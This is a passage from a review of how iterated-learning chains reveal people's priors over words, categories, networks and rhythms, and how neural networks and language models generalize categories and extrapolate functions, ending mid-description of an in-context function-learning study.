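Lewandowsky and colleagues conclude that people behave as if they know the right prior and sample from the posterior, but add that nobody can observe the prior or the sampling separately. A person might instead store many cases and recall a few new ones for each question, giving smaller totals more weight, which would look the same as Bayesian sampling. According to the Psychonomic Society's *You may know more about Egyptian Pharaohs than about your local bus*, Rachel Stephens and collaborators have since combined the prediction task with chains, in work that bears on whether people can predict all quantities equally well.

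### Names for objects and tosses of a coin

When two words compete for the same object, a learner has to estimate how often speakers use each one, and no real-world count shows what the learner expected beforehand. Reali and Griffiths (2009), in *The evolution of frequency distributions*, describe that expectation with one number, a. The prior probability that one of the words has frequency θ is proportional to θ^(a − 1) (1 − θ)^(a − 1). The prior is U-shaped when a is below 1, meaning the learner expects one word to dominate, and bell-shaped when a is above 1, meaning the learner expects a mixture.

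It is hard to estimate a from one generation of learners, because learners with very different values of a can give similar estimates. After hearing a word 3 times out of 10, a learner with a = 0.026 estimates its frequency at 30 per cent on average, and a learner with a = 1 estimates it at 33 per cent. In the first experiment, 30 students learned names for six moving objects. Each object appeared ten times, with two invented words in proportions from 0:10 to 5:5, and the students then chose a word for each object ten times. They seemed to match the proportions they had heard. On average, they chose words they had heard 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 times 0.3, 0.9, 1.6, 3.6, 4.7 and 5.0 times, respectively. Only 6 of the 30 students used a single word for each object.

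The second experiment used the same task in ten families of five students. The proportions quickly moved to the extremes, and by the fourth generation every student used one word for each object. The model fitted best with a = 0.026, which gives a steeply U-shaped prior. A model assuming that learners sample from the posterior predicted the next answer better than one assuming that they take its most probable value, with a probability of 0.41 per answer compared with 0.30.

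Reali and Griffiths think the model captures the dynamics well, but it changes too slowly. In the fitted model, more than 40 per cent of the families that started from a 5:5 split would still be mixing the two words after four generations, and no smaller value of a would make much difference. Students probably also tended to repeat the same word when the test showed them the same object ten times, so part of the apparent prior may come from how they answered the test.

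No independent measure of a exists for this task. Other studies that Reali and Griffiths review suggest that the preference varies. Hudson Kam and Newport found that children exposed to an inconsistent artificial language made it regular, while adults reproduced its inconsistencies. But adults did make it regular when one form was much more common than its many alternatives.

The third experiment tested whether the method itself pushes people to extremes. Fifty people in ten families of five watched ten coin tosses and predicted ten more. The experimenter used a two-headed or two-tailed coin for some tosses, so that the first person in each family saw a 9:1 split. In nine of the ten families, the predictions moved towards an even split. In the tenth, the first person predicted ten tails, and later members also made extreme predictions. A two-part prior fitted the answers significantly better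 than a single prior. It puts 95 per cent of its weight on an almost perfectly fair coin and the rest on a U-shaped prior that allows for biased coins.

The contrast between words and coins shows that chains don't automatically remove variety. The coin result is also consistent with what people have learned about coins, although Reali and Griffiths did not measure that knowledge separately.

### Causes, positions and sentences

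Other experiments have compared a chain's result with a separate test of the same people or similar people. Yeung and Griffiths (2015), in *Identifying expectations about the strength of causal relationships*, ran chains in which people judged how strongly a cause produces its effect, and the computer used each judgement to generate examples for a later trial. The resulting prior was quite unlike those theorists had proposed. On a separate set of judgements, a Bayesian model with this prior compared favourably with the alternatives.

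Langlois and colleagues (2021), in *Serial reproduction reveals the geometry of visuospatial representations*, used chains to study memory for positions in an image. Each person marked where they remembered seeing a dot, and the next person saw the dot in that position. The chains' biases correlated with how accurately people could tell nearby positions apart. This supports using chains as a measure, but it also means that memory is more precise in some parts of an image than others, so a researcher who assumes constant precision could get the prior wrong.

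Meylan, Nair and Griffiths (2021), in *Evaluating Models of Robust Word Recognition with Serial Reproduction*, used chains to evaluate models of word recognition. People listened to a recorded sentence and repeated it for the next person, as in the game of Telephone. A listener who isn't sure whether someone bought a "bear" or a "pear" at a farmers' market will probably report a pear, because pears are more likely there. The changes people make therefore show what they expect others to say.

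Meylan and colleagues compared the changes with the predictions of 11 language models, ranging from simple word counts to grammatical parsers and neural networks. Models that represent the preceding words in an abstract form, such as phrase structure, predicted the changes best. This comparison does not require the chains to converge, since even a short chain moves towards what people expect. But it ranks only those 11 models, and does not separately test whether listeners' expectations caused the changes. Poor memory for long sentences could also favour some kinds of change.

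### Networks of friends and paths

Networks allow far more hypotheses than a pair of words does. Eight people have 28 possible friendships between them, which gives about 270 million possible networks. *Quantifying Human Priors over Social and Navigation Networks* (Bravo-Hermsdorff, 2023) tested what people expect of such networks, using chains with over 1,200 online participants in total. Each person saw some of the links and non-links between a set of points and guessed the rest. The next person saw a random part of the completed network. The task was the same whether the points were described as students or coworkers linked by friendship, neighbourhoods linked by borders, or nature sites linked by trails.

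To encourage people to answer from their real expectations, the instructions told them that there was a true answer and a reward for guessing it, although no true answer existed.

Most studies use only the last answers in a chain, when the starting point no longer affects them. Bravo-Hermsdorff instead fitted the prior to every step, choosing the one that made the answers most probable given the links each person saw. This uses more of the data and doesn't require showing that the chains have settled. But it assumes that everyone has the same prior and samples from the posterior, so a good fit is not strong evidence for that assumption. Answers did not differ significantly between chains that hid different fractions of the links. This gives some support for sampling, since results often change with the amount of data when people choose the most probable answer instead.

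In all four stories, people expected larger networks to have a smaller share of their possible links, although the number of links per point rose slowly. They expected links to be spread evenly in networks of four or five points, and a few well-connected hubs in networks of six or more. The stories differed in how many triangles (three points all linked to one another) people expected, with more among friends than among places.

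The last result matches what sociologists find in real social networks, where two friends of the same person tend to be friends with each other. No one has measured the prior over these small networks in another way, and Bravo-Hermsdorff did not compare the measured prior with real networks of the same size. The results cover only networks of up to eight points, because people seemed to lose interest with ten or more.

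### Shared and learned priors

Chains can also show whether people from different societies have the same expectations. The best evidence comes from rhythm. In *Integer Ratio Priors on Musical Rhythm Revealed Cross-culturally by Iterated Reproduction* (Jacoby and McDermott, 2017), listeners heard short rhythms with random gaps between the sounds. Each listener reproduced the rhythm, heard their own version, and reproduced that. After a few rounds, the gaps moved towards simple whole-number ratios, such as 1:1:2.

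The priors from the chains also correctly predicted an independent measure, how well listeners could tell rhythms apart. In the United States, musicians and non-musicians had similar priors. Members of an indigenous Amazonian society also favoured whole-number ratios, but their prior differed from the Americans'.

Jacoby and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to 39 groups in 15 countries, in *Commonality and variation in mental representations of music revealed by a cross-cultural comparison of rhythm priors in 15 countries*. Every group favoured some whole-number ratios, but groups differed in how much weight they gave each ratio, often in line with the local music.

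The ratios a group prefers must therefore be largely learned. The general preference for whole-number ratios may be innate, but the chains don't establish this, because all the groups grew up with music. If most music uses such ratios, listeners everywhere could have learned to prefer them. That would leave open why most music uses them. One possibility is that rhythms with simple ratios survive transmission better because listeners already favour them. The prior and the music people learn it from would then help to maintain each other.

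Other chains clearly reflect things people have learned, such as how long pharaohs reigned and that most coins are fair. The rise in triangles among friends could also come from experience, and Bravo-Hermsdorff has been planning to test this with a linguist who works with the Yawanawá and Xinane peoples of the Amazon. Both societies consider marriage between the children of a brother and a sister ideal, but forbid marriage between the children of two brothers or two sisters. Norms like these might change what people expect of a social network.

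Almost all the other participants in this section were American or Australian, and many were students, so a prior they share may not be universal.

### When the prior gets in the way

A chain of learners can also pass on solutions to a practical problem. Each person can improve on what they inherit, but they first have to remember or reconstruct it, and their prior biases the reconstruction towards what they find natural. Thompson and Griffiths (2021), in *Human biases limit cumulative innovation*, asked whether this bias keeps a group from finding the best solution.

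In their model, a design is a number, such as the length of a tool. People's prior has a mean of μ, and the best possible design is θ*. Each person moves the design a fraction A of the way towards θ* by trial and error, and imperfect memory moves it a fraction λ of the way towards μ. Here λ is the weight that Xu and Griffiths's model of reproduction gives to the prior, so it grows with the noise in memory. The two movements balance when the average design is

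μ + [A / (A + λ)] (θ* − μ)

If memory is perfect, λ is zero and the chain reaches the best design. Otherwise it settles in between, however many generations there are.

To test this, Thompson and Griffiths recruited 1,250 people online and arranged them in chains of ten. Participants designed arrowheads for a virtual hunt by setting the length and base width, each between 50 and 150 pixels. One group of 250 people only copied the previous person's arrowhead from memory after seeing it for three seconds. Their average arrowhead, 103 pixels wide and 108 long, served as the estimate of μ.

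The other 1,000 people copied the inherited arrowhead in the same way, tried up to four variations within 30 pixels of their copy, and saw how many calories each one earned. They then made a final arrowhead for a bonus payment. Each person worked in one of four environments, which had the same scoring rule but different best designs. The highest possible score was 1,000.

| Distance from the average arrowhead to the best one | Average score |
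|---|---|
| 12 pixels in width, 8 in length | 950 |
| 28 pixels in width, 8 in length | 934 |
| 12 pixels in width, 33 in length | 883 |
| 28 pixels in width, 33 in length | 856 |

People scored worse where the best design was further from the average arrowhead, although the difference between the last two environments was not significant. Scores stopped rising after the third generation, so more generations would probably not have closed the gap. In simulations of learners who inherited designs perfectly and kept the best of four random variations, the chains approached the best design in every environment.

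People's arrowheads were on average about a third of the way from μ to θ*. In the model, this means that λ was about twice A, so memory pulled designs toward μ about twice as strongly as trial and error pushed them toward θ*. Thompson and Griffiths report that μ and the distance to θ* together account for 97 per cent of the variation in the arrowheads, but this overstates the fit. Since μ is the same for everyone, the figure seems to measure variation from zero, and any arrowheads of about 100 pixels would give a high value.

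Unlike the other chains, these have a clear independent test. The group that only copied provided the prior, which predicted how well other people would do at a different task. But it may not be a prior about arrowheads. The average copy was close to 100 by 100, the middle of the range, and people who make random errors on a slider with two ends also tend to drift towards the middle. The prediction would still hold in that case, because anything that pulls copies towards the middle holds back progress towards a design near the edge, but it would be weaker evidence of what people expect arrowheads to look like.

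The experiment also gave people fewer ways to correct a bias than they usually have. Each person saw one earlier design for three seconds, while someone learning to build a canoe can usually look at several canoes and copy the best. Thompson and Griffiths say they do not know whether choosing among several models would weaken or strengthen the effect of priors.

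## How people and networks generalize categories

When people answer by moving a slider, an experimenter can't easily separate what they expect from how they handle sliders. Category tasks reduce this problem because the learner only has to say which group an object belongs to. If the objects have a few simple features, the experimenter can list every possible grouping.

### An object that could go either way

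Suppose someone learns that a green diamond is a "dax" and that a purple diamond and a purple circle are both "feps", and then has to name a green circle. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2021) uses examples like this to compare learners. A learner who has concluded that colour decides the name will answer "dax". A learner who compares the green circle with each remembered object could answer either way, because the circle shares its colour with the dax and its shape with a fep.

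"Dax" could mean anything green or only green diamonds, and the three examples fit both meanings perfectly.

Psychologists call learners rule-based if they use as few features as the examples require, and exemplar-based if they compare all of an object's features with those of remembered objects. People differ in a similar way in function learning, where some continue a rule and others stay close to the examples.

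Learners may also favour one feature over another. Dasgupta and colleagues separate the two biases by changing the training objects while always testing learners on the green circle.

| Condition | Training objects | Rule-based learner | Exemplar-based learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Green diamond (dax), purple circle (fep) | Depends on the favoured feature | Depends on the favoured feature |
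| Zero shot | Green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep) | Dax | Dax |
| Partial exposure | Green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep), purple circle (fep) | Dax | Either |

"Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems" predicts that people will answer by shape under cue conflict, because earlier research found that people, including children, tend to extend names to objects of the same shape. Under partial exposure, it predicts that people will switch to colour, since the purple diamond shows that shape doesn't determine the name. The paper's experiments tested machines, so they did not check these predictions about people.

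### Six ways to divide eight objects

In 1961 the psychologists Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins studied a larger set of possible categories. Objects that can be large or small, black or white, and round or square come in eight kinds, and there are 70 ways to pick four of them as a category. Many of these categories differ only in which features are used in which role, and grouping those together leaves six types.

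| Type | Example of a category | Number of categories | Accuracy of a learner who only compares objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | All the black objects | 6 | 77% |
| II | Black squares and white circles | 6 | 64% |
| III | The black objects, but one swaps places with a white object that also differs from it in one other feature | 24 | 71% |
| IV | The same, but the swapped objects differ in all three features | 8 | 72% |
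| V | The same, but the swapped objects differ only in colour | 24 | 66% |
| VI | Four objects, any two of which share exactly one feature | 2 | 58% |

People learn Type I fastest, then Type II, then Types III, IV and V, which are about equally hard, and finally Type VI. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) describes a later replication by Robert Nosofsky and colleagues, in which 40 people worked on each type. They sorted squares and triangles that were large or small and had solid or dotted lines inside, and learned from feedback over repeated blocks of trials.

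The last column of the table is calculated for a learner that has stored all eight objects and classifies by similarity. The similarity between two objects starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.3 for each feature on which they differ. The probability of a correct answer is an object's total similarity to its own category divided by its total similarity to all eight objects. This learner finds Type II harder than Types III, IV and V. People find Type II easier than those three, so they must be doing something else, such as looking for a rule or concentrating on the two features that matter.

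However, *Complexity Measures and Concept Learning* (2014) argues that the familiar order appears only when adults learn to classify objects with separable features, which are easy to tell apart, such as size and colour. In many other settings the order differs, and Type II is hard.

### Chains over the six types

Griffiths, Christian and Kalish (2006), in *Revealing Priors on Category Structures Through Iterated Learning*, used the six types to test whether chains can recover a prior that psychologists already knew something about. Students and other members of two American universities saw drawings of amoebae whose nuclei were large or small, black or white, and round or square, and learned that some belonged to one species.

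One experiment showed 117 people two members of a species, and another showed 73 people three. Participants then chose which group of four was the whole species. Their options were all the groups that contained the examples, 15 after two examples and 5 after three. The computer drew the examples for a later trial from the group they chose. Everyone completed six chains of ten steps, each starting from a different type, mixed with trials that did not depend on their earlier answers. The examples and options stayed on the screen together, so participants did not have to remember them.

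This task removes one difficulty in measuring a prior, because every option contains four amoebae and so all the options that fit the examples give them the same probability. The posterior is then just the prior, rescaled to sum to one over those options. If a person sees two amoebae that differ only in size, the groups that fit are two of Type I, one of Type II, six of Type III, two of Type IV and four of Type V. Under the prior that Griffiths and colleagues estimated from people's choices, the two Type I groups have a combined posterior probability of 82 per cent.

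| Type | Share if all 70 groups were equally probable | Estimated prior, two examples | Estimated prior, three examples | Prior of each single group, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 8.6% | 68.7% | 65.1% | 11.5% |
| II | 8.6% | 13.6% | 19.5% | 2.3% |
| III | 34.3% | 4.8% | 4.0% | 0.20% |
| IV | 11.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.15% |
| V | 34.3% | 7.9% | 6.2% | 0.33% |
| VI | 2.9% | 3.9% | 4.4% | 2.0% |

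The chains behaved as the theory predicts. With two examples, they stabilized after two or three steps, whichever type they started from. With three examples, the data constrained people more, and the chains were still moving towards Type I after ten steps. A Bayesian model with the estimated prior predicted the share of each type at each step with correlations of 0.997 and 0.992.

The estimates agree with the learning order, except for Type VI. A single Type VI group was about six times as probable as a single Type V group and nearly as probable as a single Type II group, although Type VI is the hardest to learn. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that people struggle with Type VI in learning experiments because they have to remember which objects belong to the group, and that they may notice its symmetry when all the objects are in view. If so, the order of difficulty in learning partly reflects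 the demands on memory.

The close fit is less impressive than it looks. Preliminary analyses suggested that some people were choosing at random, so Griffiths and colleagues used the model to identify and exclude them, keeping 69 of 117 participants in one experiment and 64 of 73 in the other. Someone with no preference among the 70 groups would also seem to choose at random, so this procedure excludes the people with the weakest priors.

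The similarity between the two estimated priors is not evidence that people sample from their posterior. If learners squared the posterior odds before choosing, both experiments would yield the squared prior, because every remaining option has the same likelihood. The true preference for Type I could therefore be weaker than the table suggests.

Each participant also learned from their own answers. In their longer 2008 article, Griffiths and colleagues describe chains in which the next learner can be the same person or someone else. *Homogeneity of Memory Errors in Abstract Visual Pattern Recall* cites one iterated-learning study that found largely equivalent biases in both designs, but the paper's own participants made errors that were more similar within one person than between people.

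### Chains over objects without clear features

Real categories often have features that vary continuously, and sometimes the features themselves are unclear. In *Nonparametric Hierarchical Bayesian Models of Categorization*, Canini (2011) studied such objects with Griffiths, Wolf Vanpaemel and Kalish. They used four sets of 64 shapes, with each set forming an eight-by-eight grid. Two sets had separable features. One contained rectangles that varied in width and height, and the other contained circles that varied in diameter and in the angle of a line drawn from the centre to the edge. The remaining two sets contained irregular blobs, whose dimensions people can't readily pick out.

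A person's prior over groupings depends on which objects look alike to them, so the researchers first asked 91 people to arrange the shapes on a screen with similar ones close together. The resulting layout of the circles matched the grid almost exactly. The rectangles formed a horseshoe, with tall narrow ones at one end, wide short ones at the other and large squares in between.

The main experiment had 1,440 participants in 96 chains of 15 people. Two thirds were online workers and the rest were students at Berkeley. Each person learned to sort 32 of the 64 shapes into two categories, then sorted all 64 without feedback. A random half of those answers trained the next person. Chains started from four different groupings. Canini measured the complexity of each person's categories with a statistical model that counts how many clusters of similar shapes a category contains.

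| Shapes | Categories that people tended to produce late in the chains | Clusters per category |
|---|---|---|
| Circles | Split by diameter alone or by angle alone | 1.6 |
| Rectangles | Tall versus wide, or nearly square versus elongated | 2.6 |
| Blobs, one set | Segments of a ring of similar shapes, with ragged edges | 3.4 |
| Blobs, other set | No clear pattern | 4.9 |

Within each set of shapes, chains from all four starting points reached a similar complexity. Canini concludes that people favour a few simple categories when the features are separable, and consider a wider variety of more complex categories when the features are not separable. The result for the circles agrees with the preference for Type I, because both involve a rule about one feature.

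The results for the blobs are harder to interpret, because a person who sorted them almost at random would also produce categories with many clusters. A high count may therefore reflect a weak prior instead of a preference for complex categories. Canini raises this possibility for the noisier set, and adds that people may have seen features in that set that his analysis missed.

Canini also replaced 445 people who had put more than twice as many shapes in one category as in the other, because chains can otherwise end with everything in one category. The amoeba experiments fixed category sizes in advance. Neither study can therefore show whether people expect categories to be equal in size, and Canini's final distributions describe only the part of the prior that covers fairly balanced categories.

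### Rules and exemplars in networks

The same tests work on a network because they need only training examples and an answer. Dasgupta and colleagues define a network's exemplar bias as its accuracy on the test objects after zero-shot training minus its accuracy after partial exposure. A rule-based network scores zero because the extra examples don't change its rule. The researchers define feature bias as accuracy under cue conflict minus 0.5, which is chance accuracy.

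The researchers first checked the measure on systems whose behaviour they understood. The objects were points scattered around the corners of a square. Logistic regression, which here draws a straight boundary and so is rule-based by design, had no exemplar bias. A Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel, which generalizes by similarity, had a large exemplar bias that grew as its length scale was shortened. Small neural networks fell in between, and wider ones had more exemplar bias.

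They then trained an LSTM, an older kind of network for text, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The irrelevant feature was the word "film". In the zero-shot condition, no training review contained the word and every test review did, and the network classified about 84 per cent of the test reviews correctly. In partial exposure, half of the training reviews with one sentiment contained "film", and none with the opposite sentiment did. Accuracy on reviews with the opposite sentiment that contained "film" then fell to 30 per cent, well below chance. The extra examples changed how the network classified, even though it could have kept the rule it learned in the zero-shot condition without losing training accuracy.

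Networks trained on photographs of celebrities showed the same exemplar bias. One network learned to judge whether people were male and was tested on blond men, whom it had never seen. It was right 60 per cent of the time when its training photographs included blond women, and 75 per cent when Dasgupta and colleagues removed them. The size of the bias depended on which features they paired, but not on the depth or width of the network. A simple correlation between the features did not explain the bias, since another mixture of photographs with the same correlation did not produce it.

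Dasgupta and colleagues expect people to follow the rule under partial exposure. If people do, these networks generalize differently from them, and making the networks bigger did not make them more like people.

### Learning from the weights and from the prompt

Chan and colleagues found that transformers generalize differently on this test depending on whether the examples are stored in their weights or given in the prompt. They used the partial-exposure design with artificial objects, each made of two blocks of 32 random-looking numbers, so that the network had no reason to favour either feature. Transformers that learned the examples in their weights followed the rule completely. Transformers that had learned to use examples in the prompt, and were then given the same examples there, split their answers evenly between the two labels, as an exemplar-based learner would.

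The result for in-weights learning seems to contradict Dasgupta and colleagues, whose networks also learned through their weights but relied on similarity. The two studies used different architectures and different objects, and either difference could explain the conflict. At the least, a researcher can't assume that the in-weights prior measured in one network holds for others.

Chan and colleagues then gave the test to language models, with words for colours and shapes as the features and nonsense words as the labels. Under cue conflict, a model with 70 billion weights generalized by colour more often than by shape, the reverse of the preference psychologists report in people. Chan and colleagues used the model's preference for colour as a baseline and measured how much more often it relied on the feature that partial exposure had shown to matter. It relied on that feature somewhat more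 often for both colour and shape, so its in-context generalization was partly rule-based. The effect was weaker in a model with 7 billion weights and almost absent in one with 1 billion.

Transformers trained from scratch on artificial objects did not become more rule-based with more layers, more attention heads or more classes of object, but they did when Chan and colleagues trained them on prompts that required a rule. Chan and colleagues suggest that ordinary text contains enough rule-like structure to teach models to generalize this way, but that only larger models learn to do so. The models date from 2022, and the result does not measure how rule-based current models are.

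The evidence on the six types is also dated. *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the types' order of difficulty for Claude 2, a 2023 language model, differed from the human order. Networks trained on suitable generated tasks come closer. In *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (2024), one such network matched the human order, except that Types II and III swapped places at some settings.

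The human ranking may also be the wrong standard for a language model. It comes from people who had to remember each object. A model with all the examples in its prompt is closer to the people in the chains, who chose among amoebae with everything on the screen, and for them Type VI was far from the least probable. A model that learns Type VI fairly easily may therefore differ from people in the learning experiments but resemble those in the chains.

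Researchers have also recently studied the categories that models learn from text. *LECAT* (2026) uses the probabilities a language model assigns to different completions to test whether the model has learned which features go with a category, extends them to new cases and applies them only in suitable contexts. This measures knowledge stored in the weights, and would not show how a model sorts eight unfamiliar objects.

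### Shape and texture

The best-known test of a network's feature bias uses pictures in which shape and texture conflict. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) combined the outline of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and picked one of 16 categories, and were told there was no right or wrong answer. The networks were convolutional neural networks, then the standard design for image recognition, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

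Shape bias is the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. It was 95.9 per cent for people. Among the networks, it was 42.9 per cent for AlexNet, 31.2 per cent for GoogLeNet, 22.1 per cent for ResNet-50 and 17.2 per cent for VGG-16.

Texture is enough to label many of the photographs in ImageNet, so the training data don't favour shape over texture. Geirhos and colleagues show this with networks that can only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which are too small to contain the outline of most objects. The right label was still among the networks' top five predictions for 70 per cent of ImageNet photographs. Ordinary photographs, like the rabbits, therefore don't distinguish the shape hypothesis from the texture hypothesis.

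Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer helped identify the object, and trained a new ResNet-50 on these images. Its shape bias was 81 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for the same architecture trained on ordinary photographs. The new network was also more robust to most kinds of image distortion, although it was less accurate on ordinary photographs.

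*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard image networks still relied mostly on texture in a small cue-conflict test, and that training them with guidance from language shifted them markedly towards shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports a similar shift from training modelled on the way human vision develops. These changes in training data and method narrowed the gap between networks and people, but none of these comparisons shows that size alone would have done so.

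The size of the gap depends on how well the pictures separate shape from texture, and two recent critiques suggest that they do so imperfectly. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows pictures whose supposed textures contain outlines. The same problem is plausible in some of the original pictures, because Geirhos and colleagues often made the textures of manufactured objects from images of many copies, such as rows of bottles. A network that labels a picture with this texture "bottle" may be responding to small bottle shapes.

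The background also affects measured shape bias. In the original pictures, the conflicting texture covers both the object and the background. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) removed the texture from the background and left it on the object. This increased the shape bias of networks trained on ordinary photographs about as much as training on repainted pictures had increased it on the usual test. A network's score can therefore rise a great deal without any change in how it represents shape.

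The score also excludes answers that match neither cue. A network that named the shape in 8 pictures out of 100, the texture in 2 and something else in the other 90 would have a shape bias of 80 per cent, close to that of the retrained ResNet-50, even though it recognized almost nothing.

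## How neural networks and language models extrapolate functions

A neural network trained on examples of a function produces an output for every input, including inputs far from any example. Its outputs for those distant inputs depend on the type of units it contains, how training adjusted them, and how the new inputs differ from the training inputs.

### Straight lines beyond the data

Many networks use ReLU units, which output the sum of their weighted inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. As a single input x varies, a unit's output is flat on one side of some point and a sloped straight line on the other. A network with one layer of these units adds up these bent lines, so its slope can change only where one of them bends. For example, max(0, x) − 2 max(0, x − 1) rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0 at x = 2. It fits a hump between 0 and 2 quite well, but it has no bends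 after x = 1, so it keeps falling and predicts −98 at x = 100.

This argument doesn't establish how far away the last bend is. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that the predictions of ReLU networks become almost straight as soon as the inputs leave the training range. They trained networks of different depths and widths on curved functions and fitted lines to the predictions outside that range. The lines always explained more than 99 per cent of the variation. They also proved a version of this result for a very wide two-layer network trained in tiny steps. Along any direction from the origin, the slope approaches a fixed value, and its difference from that value shrinks in proportion to one over the distance.

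The proof relies on the fact that training such a network is equivalent to making predictions with the neural tangent kernel. The in-weights prior of a very wide network can therefore take the same mathematical form as the priors that psychologists fit to people.

The networks failed to extrapolate quadratics, cosines and square roots. They extrapolated linear functions, but only when the training inputs lay in every direction from the origin. The errors were much larger when one input was constant in training or some inputs were always negative.

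Many people also extend a curve in a straight line. However, a network of this kind has no bias toward increasing lines. Negating all the training outputs negates the kernel's predictions, so the network, unlike people, learns y = x and y = −x equally well.

### Drifting to a constant

Networks extrapolate differently when their units level off, as tanh does at −1 and 1. Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, proved that a network of tanh units approaches a constant as the input grows in any direction. *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) adds that the network approaches this constant exponentially fast, and does so near the border of the training data.

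Networks that process images and text can extrapolate to a constant for another reason. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on increasingly unusual inputs, such as rotated digits and sketches of objects. The predictions moved towards the optimal constant solution, the answer that would do best on the training data if the network had to give the same answer for every input. This is the average training output for squared error, or the share of each label in the training data for a network that assigns probabilities to labels.

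Kang and colleagues trace this to the way signals pass through the layers. After training, each layer responds mainly to the few directions in which the training inputs vary. An unusual input has less of its signal in those directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer, and the output depends mostly on the constants that the network adds along the way. Kang and colleagues calculated that these constants alone would produce an output close to the optimal constant solution. The pattern did not hold for adversarial inputs, which are altered to mislead the network, and the researchers say they can't yet predict when it will hold.

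Their image networks also had ReLU-type designs, but the results don't conflict with Xu and colleagues' theorem, which is about inputs that grow ever larger in one direction. A sketch of a dog is a different kind of picture from a photograph of a dog, not a larger version of it. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) connects the two cases by suggesting that, for ReLU networks with a very large number of inputs, the neural tangent kernel is nearly constant unless the inputs are very large. A constant kernel treats every new input as equally related to all the examples, so it gives the same prediction everywhere.

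Some people also give flat answers outside the training range, but at a different level. The table shows the answers calculated from each rule for the bar-length experiment by DeLosh and colleagues, where the training amounts ran from 30 to 70. Nobody trained networks on these data.

| Rule | Linear function at an amount of 99 | Arch at an amount of 99 |
|---|---|---|
| True function | 248 | 10 |
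| Continue in a straight line, as ReLU networks tend to | 248 | 80 |
| Repeat the nearest learned response, as exemplar learners do | 184 | 177 |
| Give the average learned response, the optimal constant solution | 140 | 199 |

The students' average answer was close to the straight line for the arch, but below it for the linear function.

People may come closer to the optimal constant early in learning. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) showed in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* that networks learning a set of categories start by matching the overall frequency of each label and ignoring the input. They trained people on the same task over three days and reported the same early phase. These results concern the first stage of training, though, while Kang and colleagues studied networks that had finished training.

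Whether the constant is a cautious answer depends on what the network learned to predict. In one task, Kang and colleagues gave 1 point for naming the right class of image out of ten, −4 for a wrong class and 0 for abstaining. Guessing a class earns −3.5 points on average, so a network trained to predict the points abstained more often as the images became less like those it was trained on, but a network trained only to name the class never abstained.

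### Waves and built-in shapes

ReLU networks extrapolate in straight lines and tanh networks extrapolate as constants, so neither can continue a wave. Ziyin and colleagues trained both on a sine wave, using inputs from −5 to −1 and from 1 to 5. The networks fitted the wave where they had examples but did not continue it below −5 or above 5. People seem to give waves a low prior probability, whereas a standard network effectively gives them none outside the training data.

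Ziyin and colleagues replaced the network's units with ones that compute x + sin²(ax)/a, which combines a steady rise with a repeating wave. They proved that a wide enough network of these units can match any well-behaved periodic function over all inputs, but the proof doesn't guarantee that training will find the right weights. In their test, the trained network learned the correct frequency of a sine wave but got its height slightly wrong. They recommend setting a between 5 and 50 for data that probably repeat and below about 0.56 for ordinary tasks.

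A researcher can thus choose a network's prior by choosing its units, much like adding a periodic kernel to a Gaussian process. Xu and colleagues likewise found that units that square their input let a two-layer network extrapolate a quadratic, but a four-layer network with these units failed because it produced polynomials of higher degree. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) mixes ReLU units with squaring units and units that leave their input unchanged, so that training can select the ones that suit the task.

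Later work has mostly clarified when extrapolation succeeds. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) explains that a ReLU network can continue a piecewise linear function indefinitely if all the corners lie inside the training region. A network of units that level off also stays close to a function that levels off, even though it has learned nothing about the function outside the training region.

Newer architectures still have trouble with periodic functions. *FAN* (2024) reports that transformers failed on periodic functions outside the training range, and that a design with sines and cosines built in did much better. *Do Transformers Have the Ability for Periodicity Generalization?* (2026) still finds failures on composite periodic patterns, but it did not test models that write out their reasoning before answering. A model that can work out the formula for a periodic function in writing might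 not need a prior for such functions built into its units.

### Number pairs in a prompt

When a language model learns from examples in its prompt, its units determine its answers less directly. Coda-Forno and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3 favoured increasing functions, as people do, and that examples in the prompt could shift this preference.

In *Large Language Models Are Good In-Context Function Learners*, Voudouris, Akata and Schulz (2025) gave small Llama models (1 to 8 billion weights) up to 199 examples. The models made smaller errors on smoother functions. The researchers call this human-like because people in earlier experiments learned predictable functions better, but they did not test people on the same task. Smoother functions are also easier for any learner that uses nearby examples.

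Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, then ran a larger study with functions drawn from two kinds of Gaussian process. One used the squared-exponential kernel, which gives smooth curves. The other used the Matérn ½ kernel, which gives jagged curves, with the correlation between outputs falling as e^(−d/ℓ) at distance d, where ℓ is the length scale. Each kernel had a length scale of 1 or 8. The functions had one to four inputs, and the researchers drew the input values at random between 0 and 29.

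Each prompt contained between 0 and 49 examples and a new input, and asked for only a number in response. The main models were Qwen-3 with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers repeated the tests with models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families.

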